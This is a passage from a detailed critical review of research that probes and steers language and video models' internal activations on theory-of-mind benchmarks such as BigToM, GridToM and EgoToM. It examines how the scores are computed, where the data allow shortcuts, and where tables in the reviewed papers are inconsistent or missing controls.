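Using equal numbers of false-belief and true-belief triplets can keep the vector from favouring the old state of things. In a false-belief story, the positive completion names the old state and the negative one names the new state. In a true-belief story, it is the other way around. Suppose a layer's activation is the sum of a part s(p) that depends on the story and a part t(c) that depends on the completion. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives t(old) − t(new) for the false-belief story and t(new) − t(old) for the true-belief story. These cancel, so the vector keeps only what depends on how the completion fits the story. The joint direction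 of Zhu and colleagues has no such safeguard.

A vector that represents "this completion fits the story" may have nothing to do with beliefs. The same procedure might produce a similar vector from ordinary comprehension questions. Comparing the two vectors would show how much of the effect is specific to theory of mind.

### Probing twelve models

Bortoletto and colleagues studied six Llama 2 models (the base and chat versions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned on instructions). The range of sizes is unusual for this field, though all twelve models are old. Pythia's training data are public and do not include BigToM. Llama 2 came out after BigToM, so its training data may include the benchmark.

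The team trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of each story and statement. Probes for the omniscient label soon approached 100% accuracy, and even those trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia reached 95%. Such high accuracy with so small a model adds to the suspicion that a probe can predict this label from the statement alone. Probes for the protagonist's label became accurate only in the middle layers, reaching about 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B. Only the Llama figure exceeds the 75% that a linear probe can reach by combining what the character saw with what the statement describes. Chat training raised the accuracy of the best Llama probe by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 points at 13 billion and 5 points at 70 billion.

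In the early layers, the protagonist probes scored below 50%, worse than chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and note that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and set all such accuracies to 50%. But a probe that has only memorised its training examples should score about 50% on new ones. The labels may explain the lower scores. Each story comes in four versions, and any two that differ in a single fact have opposite labels. If a probe is trained on three versions of Noor's story and tested on the fourth, the two versions most like the fourth both have the opposite label, so a probe that adds up the separate facts will get it wrong. This would happen if the training and test sets contained different versions of the same stories.

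### Control tasks for the probes

A probe can fit noise in many ways when the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and in even more ways when the model is larger. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore ran two controls.

In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes, and accuracy fell to chance. For the Llama models, they take the contrast with the real labels as evidence that the probes capture structure in the activations. Pythia's accuracy on the real labels was too low for a useful contrast. The control is weaker than it sounds, because no probe, however flexible, can predict shuffled labels on examples it hasn't seen. The original version, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can then score well on new sentences by memorising words, so the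 test can detect memorisation. Shuffling also removes accidental patterns along with meaningful ones, so it can't show whether a probe relies on a shortcut, such as detecting that a statement describes damage.

The other control reduces the probe's capacity. The team used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, kept only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000, and trained probes on those. Probes trained on a small number of components generally recovered most of the accuracy. This is better evidence against memorisation, because a probe with 100 inputs is far less able to fit noise than one with 8,192, the width of Llama-2-70B's stream. But it doesn't rule out shortcuts either. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), used only this control.

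### Sensitivity to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the probing with four changes to the text, none of which alters the right answer.

| Change | What the team added | Effect on protagonist probes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ten random tokens before the statement | generally lower accuracy |
| Misleading | a statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed" | lower accuracy in every Llama model |
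| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | no improvement, generally lower accuracy |
| Initial belief | a sentence saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, placed before the swap | higher accuracy |

The team had expected the time specification to help, because many statements are true at one point in a story and false at another, and specifying the point should remove that ambiguity. The accuracy of the probes for the omniscient label hardly changed, and even the misleading statement reduced it only to about 95%.

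In the printed example of the misleading version, the irrelevant statement comes last. The probe reads the last token, so it has to recover information about an earlier sentence from the end of a later one. The omniscient probe still works under the same condition, so token position can't be the whole explanation for the protagonist probe's weaker performance. The protagonist's label requires the model to combine two facts, and that combination seems less likely to be preserved after the extra text.

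These tests measure probe accuracy, and the team steered the models with only one style of prompt. When the wording changes, a CAA vector might keep working even if probe accuracy falls, or fail even if probe accuracy stays high.

### Gains on BigToM

Bortoletto and colleagues computed and tested the vectors using Zhu and colleagues' split of the Forward Belief stories. They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model assigned to each. Each cell below shows TB / FB / Both in percent for that task.

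| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 / 44 | 66 / 71 / 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56 / 56 / 55 | 58 / 58 / 57 | 70 / 72 / 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 / 44 / 35 | 52 / 45 / 35 | 85 / 88 / 66 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 / 56 / 47 | 84 / 65 / 59 | 97 / 94 / 91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90 / 87 / 78 | 90 / 90 / 78 | 99 / 97 / 95 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69 / 75 / 56 | 69 / 76 / 59 | 92 / 97 / 89 |

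The three scores for Llama-2-13B can't all come from the same edit. With 85% on TB and 88% on FB, Both would have to be at least 73%, but the table gives 66%. According to the paper's appendix, the team chose the steering layer and strength separately for each score, so the three numbers in a row can describe three different edits. For this model, TB and Both come from layer 12 and FB comes from layer 14. At the layer 12 setting, FB must lie between 66% and 81%, below the 88% in the table.

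The appendix also shows that the options included a strength of zero (no steering), which explains why no score in the paper falls below its unsteered value. An edit that raised FB by 20 points and lowered TB by 20 would appear in the table as a gain on FB and no change on TB. The Both column protects against this best, because a single edit has to get both versions right. Even those scores may be too high if the team picked the settings on the test stories, as the layout of the results suggests. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers to try at every strength, and the best of many noisy scores will usually overstate the true one.

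The unsteered 7-billion-parameter base model raises a different problem. It scores exactly 44% on TB, FB and Both, and it does so on the other two BigToM tasks as well. So do three of the Pythia models. Equal scores mean that the model gets every pair either wholly right or wholly wrong, which is what a fixed preference for one letter would produce if the correct letters match across versions. With ITI, several of these models score 54% on all three measures instead, which looks like a switch to the other letter. (A clean switch would give 56%, so a few items must behave differently.)

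A model can therefore score about 54% on Both without reading the story. On Forward Belief, seven of the twelve models reach only 54% to 57% with CAA. These are the two smallest Llama models and five of the six Pythia models. The remaining Pythia model reaches 61%, and the larger Llama models do clearly better.

Llama-2-13B-chat provides the best evidence for CAA, because all three of its Forward Belief scores come from one edit, at layer 12 with a strength of 1. Its Both score rises from 47% to 91%, and the share of pairs with exactly one right answer falls from 46% to 9%. The model could not get that result by always choosing the same letter or by generally favouring the old state. Like Mistral, it seems to have distinguished the two versions before steering. The edit may have strengthened the influence of the character's belief, or weakened a preference for one letter that was hiding the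 distinction.

### Comparison with ITI and transfer to other tasks

CAA beats ITI in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin, but it was also tried with many more settings. Bortoletto and colleagues list only a strength for each ITI score, but both a strength and a layer for each CAA score. ITI's best strength was often zero, which means no steering, and its largest gain on Both for a Llama model on Forward Belief was 12 points, in Llama-2-13B-chat. Zhu and colleagues had gained 27 points with Mistral on the same task after searching over the number of heads as well as the strength. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of trials on separate validation stories and include a random vector of the same length as a control. Bortoletto and colleagues compare CAA only with ITI and no steering.

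To test transfer, the team applied the Forward Belief vectors to BigToM's other two tasks. The table gives the Both score in percent.

| Model | Forward Action: unsteered | ITI | CAA | Backward Belief: unsteered | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 54 | 54 | 44 | 54 | 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 37 | 37 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 37 | 46 | 55 | 33 | 42 | 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 38 | 47 | 54 | 31 | 48 | 87 |
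| Llama-2-70B | 48 | 50 | 73 | 32 | 37 | 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 52 | 52 | 60 | 52 | 54 | 80 |

On Forward Action, four of the six models end up between 53% and 55%, about what they would score by always choosing the same letter. Only Llama-2-70B improves far beyond that, so the gap between stating a belief and predicting an action remains here too.

The Backward Belief results are more impressive but also more puzzling, because Llama-2-13B-chat reaches 97% on TB and 94% on FB, compared with 82% and 72% for people. A model that scores far above people on an ambiguous task may be exploiting regularities in how GPT-4 wrote the stories. The transfer is also less complete than it seems. The vectors come from Forward Belief, but the team again chose a layer and strength for each score based on the new task.

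The paper marks some gains as statistically significant, but the marks are hard to believe. It marks a rise from 93% to 94% but not one from 72% to 97%. The marks for the Llama models are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions, yet Bortoletto and colleagues attribute them to McNemar's test in 2024 and a t-test in 2025.

The check for side effects has a similar flaw. Bortoletto and colleagues report that CAA also improves performance on BigToM's control items, in which the event is irrelevant. But all 24 accuracies in the table of control results are identical to the TB scores on Forward Belief, as are the layers and steering strengths. Twelve models are very unlikely to produce the same percentages on two different sets of questions. Either the team copied the wrong column or it ran the same items twice, so the claim that CAA leaves other abilities intact has no independent support.

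### A gain that stops short of chance

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, used CAA to study what changes inside a model when its score improves. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the January 2026 workshop *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model from Google, with vectors from 752 BigToM triplets, half true-belief and half false-belief. They derived the vectors with a method based on principal components instead of the plain average.

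Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 Forward Belief scenarios from 32.5% to 46.7%, but both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two randomly ordered options. All the scenarios were false-belief items, so the unsteered model usually reported the actual state of things, much as the unsteered Mistral did. With steering, it still did so slightly more than half the time.

An edit that merely confused the model would also push its score towards 50%. If steering had made Gemma guess on 81% of the items and left the rest alone, accuracy would have been 0.19 × 32.5 + 0.81 × 50 = 46.7%. But that much guessing would have changed about 41% of both the right and the wrong answers. Steering corrected 217 answers (32% of the wrong ones) for a net gain of 142, so it must have spoiled 75 (23% of the right ones). These changes don't quite fit guessing, and the edit seems to have had some tendency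 towards the right answer. Without true-belief items, though, nobody can distinguish that tendency from a general shift towards the old state.

The sample is also smaller than it appears. BigToM has 200 stories, so 1,000 false-belief scenarios must use each story about five times on average. The paper doesn't describe separating the stories used to fit the vectors from those used to test them.

### Probes for "cognitive actions"

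To explain the gain, Chulo and Joshi trained 45 probes for what they call cognitive actions, such as questioning an assumption, generating a hypothesis or perceiving an emotion. They took the actions from established psychological frameworks and classed 16 as analytical, 15 as emotional, 7 as metacognitive, 6 as creative and 1 as memory. For each action, Gemma-3-4B itself wrote 700 training texts, which are first-person anecdotes of two to four sentences about everyday matters such as cooking or finances.

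For each test item, the team counted how many of the 11 layers from 10 to 20 were ones where a probe detected the item's action, with and without steering. With steering, the average count rose by 1.73 for perceiving emotions and 0.85 for valuing emotions. It fell by 1.24 for questioning and 1.13 for convergent thinking, or looking for the single best solution. The abstract gives different figures for the same four actions: +2.23, +2.20, −0.78 and −1.59. The changes across whole categories were small. The count for emotional actions rose by about a third of a layer at most, and the count for analytical actions rose by 0.06 at one of the three points of measurement and fell by 0.19 at the other two.

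Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding "mediates" the improvement, but other explanations for the probe readings are at least as likely. A linear probe computes w·a + b from an activation a, so adding a steering vector v scaled by α changes the reading by α(w·v). The reading therefore changes whenever v overlaps with the probe's weights w, whether or not the model's answer changes. Chulo and Joshi fitted steering vectors for layers 14 to 30, so some of the probed layers may be ones that steering changes directly.

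The labels on the probes are also uncertain. The description for perceiving emotions covers emotions "in self/others", and a probe trained on such anecdotes might respond to any text about what goes on in someone's mind, including beliefs. Hypothesis generation, which isn't emotional, rose by 1.63 layers, nearly as much as the perception of emotions. The probes also read the model's state after an added phrase, "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is", so they don't measure the activations that produce the model's answer.

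### What would show mediation

Mediation is the causal claim that steering changes the emotional signal and that this change improves the answers. Chulo and Joshi measured accuracy with both the steering and the changed signal present and with both absent, but testing the claim requires the two cases where only one is present.

| | Emotional signal at its unsteered level | Emotional signal at its steered level |
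|---|---|---|
| **Without the steering vector** | 32.5% (measured) | about 46.7% if the signal carries the whole effect |
| **With the steering vector** | about 32.5% if the signal carries the whole effect | 46.7% (measured) |

To fill the lower left cell, an experimenter would record each story's unsteered activation along the emotion probes' directions, then steer the model while resetting the activation along those directions to the recorded values. The reset has to cover every layer after the edit, because later layers could otherwise rebuild the signal. If accuracy stayed near 46.7%, the emotional signal would be a by-product. For the upper right cell, the experimenter would leave out the steering vector and add only the change along the emotion directions. The method was available, since Jesse Vig and colleagues had used this kind of causal mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender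 bias in language models.

Both interventions should be compared with steering that uses random directions and, separately, the hypothesis-generation probe, because any large enough disturbance could move a below-chance score towards 50%. The tests should also include true-belief items.

A simpler check is to compare the emotional readings on the 292 items where steering changed the answer with those on the other 708. This needs no new runs of the model, but the published averages combine all 1,000 items. If the readings rose just as much on the 708, the rise can't by itself explain why only some answers changed.

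## GridToM: steering heads in models that read video and text

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied inference-time intervention to two 7-billion-parameter models that accept video as well as text. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who devised the method. They built a dataset called GridToM for the work, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They write in the lay summary that the model is "genuinely separating perspectives, not just guessing". The published scores support that claim in one condition but give it little or no support in several others.

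### A grid world with doors

Each GridToM video shows a floor plan on a ten-by-seven grid, with a corridor, three coloured rooms and two triangles that represent agents. In Li and colleagues' example, a white agent enters the red room and closes the door while a yellow agent watches from the corridor. The yellow agent then enters the green room, leaving the door open in the true-belief version and closing it in the false-belief version. Finally, the white agent moves from the red room to the purple one. The first-order question asks which room the yellow agent believes the white agent is in, with red and purple as the options. The right answer is purple if the green door was open and red if it was closed.

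In GridToM, a closed door blocks an agent's sight completely, and an agent behind an open door can see everything outside. These rules are unrealistic, but they make clear what each agent could perceive. Li and colleagues wanted that certainty because real footage rarely provides it. In MMToM-QA, an earlier benchmark with videos of people in their homes, a viewer often can't tell whether the person noticed an object such as a plate.

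Li and colleagues drew 27 maps by hand and generated the rest of the dataset with scripts. Each map has two sets of starting positions, two orientations and six sequences of movement into the rooms, which makes 27 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 648 stories. Each story has an open-door and a closed-door version, so the dataset has 1,296 video-text pairs. Each video has about 40 frames, and the models receive seven of them. The text is a caption that narrates every move and states whether the yellow agent can see outside the green room. A model that reads the caption therefore doesn't need the video. The team also ran text-only and video-only conditions.

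The second-order question is which room the white agent believes the yellow agent thinks the white agent is in. As the white agent leaves the red room, it sees whether the green door is open. In the true-belief versions, the door stays as it is. In the false-belief versions, the yellow agent opens or closes the door at that exact moment, so the white agent is wrong about what the yellow agent saw. For example, if the white agent sees a closed door, it should believe that the yellow agent still thinks the white agent is in the red room, even though the yellow agent has just opened the door and watched the white agent leave.

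The appendix appears to reverse the answers to the two second-order true-belief examples. When the green door is open, the white agent can tell that the yellow agent has a clear view, so the answer should be purple, but the appendix lists red. The closed-door example has the opposite error. The test itself probably used the correct answers, because people given video and text scored 99.9% on these items, which would be nearly impossible if the answers had been reversed.

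Li and colleagues used 148 samples for the probes, 75% for training and 25% for validation, and tested the models on the other 500. The total is 648, so each sample evidently contains both versions of a story. Every map yields 24 stories, and 148 is not a multiple of 24, so at least one map must appear in both the probe set and the test set. All the stories also follow the same script. The test therefore measures how well a direction transfers to new arrangements of a familiar scene, which is a narrower transfer than Zhu and colleagues' from BigToM to ToMi.

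### A shortcut in the probe data

As in the text experiments, Li and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on each attention head's output at the last token. The labels record whether a sample is correct from the perspective of the protagonist, here the yellow agent. The team built the correct and incorrect samples differently for each of a story's two versions.

In the true-belief version, the yellow agent has seen everything, so its view matches the omniscient one. The positive sample pairs the video with the correct statement, "The white agent is now in the purple room", and the negative sample pairs the same video with the statement about the red room. In the false-belief version, the positive sample pairs a video of what the yellow agent could see, with everything beyond the closed door masked, with the matching text. The negative sample contains the omniscient video.

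A probe could therefore classify the false-belief samples by detecting the mask, without representing anyone's belief. For the true-belief samples, it would only need to detect whether the statement matches the end of the video. Zhu and colleagues tested their text probes on harder data, which combined each version of a story with each statement, so no single fact was enough to infer the protagonist's label. A comparable design for GridToM would pair both the masked and the omniscient video with each statement, so that a probe that only detected the mask would fail.

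Li and colleagues report that many heads, from the middle layers to the last, predict the protagonist's label well. They also plot the samples in one head's output space, where correct and incorrect samples from the two versions form four separate clusters. They read this as evidence that the model separates perspectives and infers beliefs. But masked and unmasked videos would probably form separate clusters in any model that processes images, so the plot can't show whether the model does this or only detects the masking.

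The second-order probes avoid this problem because their positive and negative samples differ only in whether the belief statement is correct. The steering results are also some independent evidence, since the models see only the omniscient video during the test. If the first-order direction encoded only "this view is restricted", adding it should push answers towards the old room, raising FB and lowering TB.

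### Models that favour the false-belief answer

The next table gives first-order scores without steering, as TB / FB / Both in percent. For ByteDance's Doubao and the Chinese company DeepSeek, the first two columns show scores for a vision model and the last column shows scores for a text model. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

| | Video and text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
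| People | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 84.6 / 99.8 / 84.6 | 98.0 / 98.1 / 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 / 100 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 5.6 | 14.2 / 100 / 14.2 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 16.8 / 100 / 16.8 | 46.6 / 55.8 / 7.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek | 68.4 / 43.8 / 13.4 | 55.6 / 44.0 / 2.8 | 84.4 / 100 / 84.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 | 40.8 / 56.4 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 | 48.6 / 66.2 / 14.8 |
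| Llama-3.3-70B | – | – | 0.0 / 100 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | – | – | 77.8 / 47.6 / 25.4 |

With video and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o answers every false-belief item correctly but fails nearly all the true-belief ones, and in 93.8% of pairs it gets only the false-belief version right. Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.3-70B share this bias. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias on BigToM, where it usually reported the facts, and a later version of the model has that same opposite bias here. The bias therefore depends on the model as well as the test. A vector that pushes answers towards the earlier state of things, as Zhu and colleagues' joint direction seems to, would be the wrong correction for GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL.

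Li and colleagues suggest that these models rely too heavily on patterns learned from false-belief tasks. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives an earlier example of such an error. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while both are in the room. ChatGPT wrongly answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar error by GPT-3.5 on Tomer Ullman's stories about transparent containers.

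The wording of GridToM may add to the bias. Its question uses the verb "believes", which may have the same effect as "thinks" had in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), such verbs even influenced OLMo 2 13B's answers about a second character who always knows where the object is. The phrase "should be in" may be another hint that the agent is mistaken. The true-belief caption also says that the yellow agent *can* see everything outside, not that it watched the white agent move. The wording gave people no trouble, but Li and colleagues did not vary it, so they can't separate its effect from that of memorised stories.

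Young children show a similar pattern. According to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, children begin to fail true-belief items at around the age when they learn to pass false-belief ones, and pass them again only at about eight to ten. Developmental psychologists disagree about the cause. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* argues that the children understand beliefs but find the question confusing because its answer is so obvious. William Fabricius argues instead that they have no concept of belief yet and use a simpler rule, that people act successfully when they can see the scene and fail when they can't. Adults tend to err in the other direction. An experiment described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that adults who know where an object is overestimate how likely a mistaken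 character is to look there.

We can't assume that other language models share GPT-4o's bias. On the stories in *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests for comparing models with people, the models average 89.2% on true beliefs and 77.2% on false ones, while people score above 98% on both.

Li and colleagues note that GPT-4o does better on video alone, and its TB score does rise from 6.2% to 69.6%, but its FB score falls from 100% to 30.4%. If a model's answers don't depend on the door, it names the new room equally often in both versions, so its TB and FB scores add up to 100%, as GPT-4o's do. Without the caption, GPT-4o no longer favours the old room, but its answers show no sign that it has registered the door. The other four vision models' scores also add up to within three points of 100%. People had an advantage in this condition because the experimenters explained to them beforehand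 that closed doors block an agent's view.

### What steering changed

Li and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an open video model, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used the probe's weight vector as the steering direction for each chosen head. The table again gives scores as TB / FB / Both, in percent. The last column shows how far the sum of TB and FB exceeds 100%, before and after steering.

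| Model and question | Unsteered | Steered | TB + FB − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Video and text** | | | |
| LLaVA, first-order | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 63.8 / 51.6 / 22.0 | −4.0 → 15.4 |
| LLaVA, second-order | 48.7 / 39.8 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 42.2 / 10.2 | −11.5 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, first-order | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 60.4 / 97.4 / 31.2 | inconsistent (see below) |
| Qwen2-VL, second-order | 64.3 / 37.8 / 15.4 | 75.1 / 46.6 / 24.2 | 2.1 → 21.7 |
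| **Video only** | | | |
| LLaVA, first-order | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 | 54.4 / 51.2 / 16.4 | −1.0 → 5.6 |
| LLaVA, second-order | 50.1 / 41.2 / 0.3 | 55.9 / 42.2 / 12.3 | −8.7 → −1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, first-order | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 | 53.8 / 52.2 / 18.6 | 0.8 → 6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, second-order | 49.1 / 40.0 / 2.1 | 52.1 / 46.0 / 19.5 | −10.9 → −1.9 |

Every score in the table rises with steering, and the Both scores rise most consistently. But of the steered Both scores, only Qwen2-VL's inconsistent one reaches the 25% that a model would get by guessing each answer separately. LLaVA starts near zero because it gives the same answer to both versions of nearly every story. Its answers are split fairly evenly between the old room and the new one, so it doesn't favour the facts or the original place. A preference for certain colours could produce this pattern, as could a preference for the first or second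 option if the order of the rooms varies between stories.

A model with such a habit can improve its Both score without learning anything about the story. If it picks one of the two answers at random for each pair and gives it for both versions, TB and FB are each about 50% and Both is zero. If it picks at random separately for each version, TB and FB stay at about 50%, but Both rises to 25%, as does the share of pairs with neither version right. The last column of the table, TB + FB − 100%, guards against mistaking this rise in Both for better understanding. It always equals the share of pairs with both versions right minus the share with neither right, so it stays near zero under either kind of guessing.

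By this measure, LLaVA's first-order gain with video and text is real. The share of pairs with exactly one right answer falls from 94.4% to 71.4%. Pairs with both right rise from 0.8% to 22.0%, while pairs with neither right rise only from 4.8% to 6.6%. If the model had only become less consistent in its guessing, these two shares would have risen by similar amounts. The steered model's answers must therefore depend on whether the door was open. As with Mistral, steering seems to have weakened a habit that kept the model from using information it already had. TB also rises slightly more than FB, which a general push towards the old room would not cause.

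The steered model still treats the two versions alike in most pairs. It may also misunderstand much of the scene. When Li and colleagues asked the unsteered models simple questions about the agents' colours and the rooms they entered, LLaVA answered 37.4% correctly, compared with 69.4% for Qwen2-VL and 75.9% for GPT-4o.

The video-only gains are much weaker evidence. LLaVA's first-order Both score rises by 16.0 points, but the share of pairs with neither answer right also rises, by 9.4 points. For Qwen2-VL, the increases are 13.4 and 8.2 points. More than half of each gain could therefore come from less consistent guessing. The remaining excesses of 5.6 and 6.0 points are each about 2.4 standard errors above zero if the 500 pairs are treated as independent, and they would be even weaker evidence if the settings were tuned on the test items.

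On second-order questions from video alone, the results give no sign that steering improves reasoning. Steering raises Qwen2-VL's Both score from 2.1% to 19.5%, but the steered model gets neither version right in 21.4% of pairs. After steering, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA each average 49% accuracy, which is about the level of guessing. The two models started well below 50%, possibly because some of their answers were invalid.

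Qwen2-VL's second-order result with video and text is more convincing. Its excess grows from 2.1 to 21.7 points, the largest consistent improvement in the table, and the probes behind it could not use the masked video as a shortcut. The improvement appears as a fall in pairs with both answers wrong, from 13.3% to 2.5%, while the share with exactly one right answer hardly changes, from 71.3% to 73.3%. If the unsteered failures included invalid answers, steering may have helped partly by making the replies valid.

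### An inconsistent row

The copy of the paper with the ICML proceedings footer lists the steered Qwen2-VL at 60.4% on true belief (TB), 97.4% on false belief (FB) and 31.2% on Both, the share of pairs with both answers correct, for first-order questions with video and text. These scores can't all be correct for the same 500 pairs, because Both can't be lower than TB + FB − 100%, which is 57.8%.

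The gains printed beside the scores (+33.8, +0.4 and +7.6) match the differences from the unsteered row, so they don't help identify which score is wrong. If TB and FB are correct, Both lies between 57.8% and 60.4%, and steering more than doubled it, which would be the largest improvement on GridToM. If FB and Both are correct, TB is at most 33.8%, a modest gain of no more than 7.2 points. Until the team publishes a correction or the individual answers, the row can't support a claim about the size of the effect. In all the other steered rows, Both is at or above the minimum implied by TB and FB.

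The text and the table also disagree about scores on second-order tasks. Li and colleagues mention a score of 0% while discussing true-belief items, but the table gives both GPT-4o and Doubao's vision model 50.0% on second-order true-belief items.

### Strength, controls and missing tests

Li and colleagues varied K, the number of steered heads, and α, the steering strength. They found that α works between about −50 and 50. Beyond that range, the models break down abruptly and every reply becomes invalid. By the team's description, the edit shifts a head's output by α standard deviations, so a strength near 50 would push the head far outside its normal activity, assuming the steering direction has length one. Readable replies at that strength don't show that the model is otherwise working normally.

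Li and colleagues report that varying K and α within the usable range changes performance by no more than 10% on average. They take this to mean that the method doesn't depend on careful tuning. But the range includes zero, which means no steering, and negative values, which push the heads the opposite way. If performance varies little across the whole range, it is harder to argue that the direction carries a specific meaning. An average could hide large effects at particular settings, so a more informative test would compare α with −α. If the direction represents the protagonist's belief, reversing it should lower the scores.

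The team also steered along the direction for the omniscient perspective, which had a smaller effect than the protagonist's direction, suggesting that the choice of direction matters to some degree. Zhu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Mistral, where the protagonist's direction did almost nothing and steering away from the omniscient one helped. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the GridToM labels reflect both what is true for the protagonist and which video the model sees.

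Li and colleagues report no control with random directions. One would be especially useful here because any disturbance that disrupted LLaVA's tendency to give the same answer twice could raise its Both score from near zero towards 25%. Random steering might therefore have produced most of the gain in the video-only results. It would be much less likely to produce the first-order result with video and text, where pairs with both answers right outnumber pairs with both wrong by more than three to one.

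The team steered the models only on GridToM. They also trained probes on MMToM-QA, whose 134 videos show a person looking for everyday objects at home and average 1,462 frames each. That dataset offers pairs of positive and negative examples only as text, so they selected and arranged true- and false-belief samples by hand for the probes and decided against steering. The probes suggest that some heads respond to similar labels in realistic footage, but whether steering those heads would improve the models' answers remains untested. Some of the same researchers returned to video in a later paper, *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, 2026).

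Li and colleagues also do not report how steering affects tasks unrelated to beliefs, or compare it with giving the model worked examples in the prompt. They could have checked for one possible side effect by repeating their existing questions about colours and rooms while steering the model. A higher score would suggest that LLaVA had become better at following the scene in general, and a lower one would mean that steering had improved its answers to belief questions but weakened its basic comprehension.

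## First-person video and negotiation

Two systems from 2026 apply related edits to video of real people and to negotiations. VisionToM freezes the language model's weights and trains many small networks to compute its edits, while CoSToM trains the model itself. Both learn much more from labelled data than the simple probes used in inference-time intervention (ITI).

### Questions about a camera wearer

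VisionToM's main test is *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about first-person video. The five-minute clips come from Ego4D, a collection of recordings from wearable cameras. Each question is about the wearer's goal, belief or next actions at a chosen moment. For example, the correct belief for someone building a computer is that the processor assembly still needs more components, and the correct next actions for someone ironing a shirt are to adjust the sleeve, open its button and iron it.

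GPT-4-Turbo drafted the options from people's written narrations of the clips. Given a full narration, it picked a moment when the camera wearer moved on to something new and stated the goal, belief and actions that fitted what came next. It wrote the wrong options from only the narration up to that moment. The wrong beliefs and actions had to fit the wearer's true goal, so they are hard to rule out. After automatic filtering and a check by the researchers, there were 351 goal questions with three options each, and 334 belief questions and 354 action questions with four options each. Four people who tried a sample correctly answered nearly 90% of the goal questions, about 70% of the belief questions and 77% of the action questions.

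Unlike false-belief tests, these questions don't come in true-belief and false-belief versions, so there is no Both score. The wearer building the computer is right that it is unfinished, so a model can answer by judging how far the work has got, without separating the wearer's view from its own. Higher EgoToM scores therefore suggest that a model is better at interpreting purposeful behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether it can track a mistaken belief.

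The team's filters discarded questions that GPT-4-Turbo or a large Llama model kept answering correctly without the video, so that models couldn't succeed on plausibility alone. This created another weakness, because it removed so many questions whose obvious answer was correct that the obvious answer is now usually wrong. According to figures Liu's team read off the benchmark's charts, GPT-4-Turbo without the video picks the right actions about 6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Anyone who ruled out its choice and guessed among the other three options would score about 31% (94 ÷ 3) without watching anything. A method that learns from labelled EgoToM questions could pick up some of this pattern.

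### How VisionToM computes its edits

Liu's team presented VisionToM at CVPR, a computer vision conference. VisionToM's edit has two parts, one meant to strengthen visual attention and the other to guide reasoning about mental states.

For the visual part, the team makes an altered copy of each clip. An algorithm changes the pixels in 300 small steps, each chosen to make the right answer less likely, and no pixel value may move by more than 16 on a scale of 255. The model then processes both copies with the same question. For each attention head, the visual vector is the average difference between its outputs at the last token:

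δ_V = (1/S) Σ (output for the clean clip − output for the altered clip)

Here S is the number of pairs. The name "visual attention" may be an overstatement. Because the alterations target the right answer, the vector contrasts a model that is likely to give that answer with one that isn't, and this difference need not depend on how closely the model attends to the picture in either case.

For the reasoning part, the clip stays the same and the text changes. The model processes the question with the correct answer and with each wrong one. Wrong answers can be wrong in many ways, so the team doesn't rely on one average difference. It sorts each head's wrong-answer outputs into between 2 and 15 clusters and trains a small two-layer network for each cluster. The network f takes a wrong-answer output x⁻ and learns a correction that brings it close to the matching right-answer output x⁺, by minimising

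‖ x⁻ + f(x⁻) − x⁺ ‖²

When the model answers a new question, the method finds the cluster closest to each head's output and uses that cluster's network to compute the correction δ_T. It then adds α(δ_V + δ_T) to the output of the chosen heads just before the output projection, the same place ITI makes its edit. The team steered the 64 heads with the best probes, using a strength of α = 1. All three question types share the same visual heads, but each has its own reasoning heads.

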